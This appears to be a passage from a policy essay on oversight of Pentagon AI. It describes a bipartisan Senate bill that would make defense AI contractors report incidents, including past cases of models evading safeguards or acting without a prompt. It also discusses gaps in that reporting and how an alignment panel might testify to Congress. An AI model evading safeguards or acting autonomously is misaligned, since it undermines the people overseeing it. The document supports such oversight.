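The bill most relevant to an alignment panel is about reporting. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who asked the steering committee to study China's AI, and Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in the fall. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms. The Secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would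 have to:

- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that it is material;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

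The bill's sponsors emphasize different dangers. Banks told Vincent that it would help the Pentagon stop insider threats and protect America's lead in AI. Gillibrand warned that the department was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their coalition is useful for a panel because a senator concerned mainly with spies and one concerned mainly with safety would both want to see the same incident reports.

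Even under the bill, the department might receive the sample warning late or not at all. The seven-day reporting period starts when the company decides that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to decide can report late. A small developer with a $20 million contract would fall below the threshold. The fault in the sample warning appears in the department's own logs, which a company may have no right to see on a classified network. The bill would require companies to report what they know about their models, but it would not by itself require the department to report what its users have found.

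The repository of system failures proposed in the Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 could fill some of that gap. But it is part of the rules on autonomous weapons, so officials might leave out an office tool like GenAI.mil. If the final law included general-purpose models, a panel could compare a company's reports with what military users saw and identify faults that appeared only in military use.

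The Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

None of these provisions was law in early December. Banks and Gillibrand had recently proposed their bill when Vincent wrote about it on October 8. The Senate's defense bill was still stalled, and Congress had not finished the annual act. That act is still the most likely way for reporting rules to become law, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

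Without a new law, a subcommittee could invite the panel's members to testify, as senators did with the laboratory directors in 1990. The directors could make their recommendation in public without revealing how the warhead worked. An alignment panel could likewise tell senators publicly that a model should lose its access to files, and leave the logs for a closed session. Its charter or contract would have to let its members speak to Congress without their sponsor's permission. Otherwise, the department could stop them from testifying, or end the panel afterward, as it tried to end JASON in 2019.
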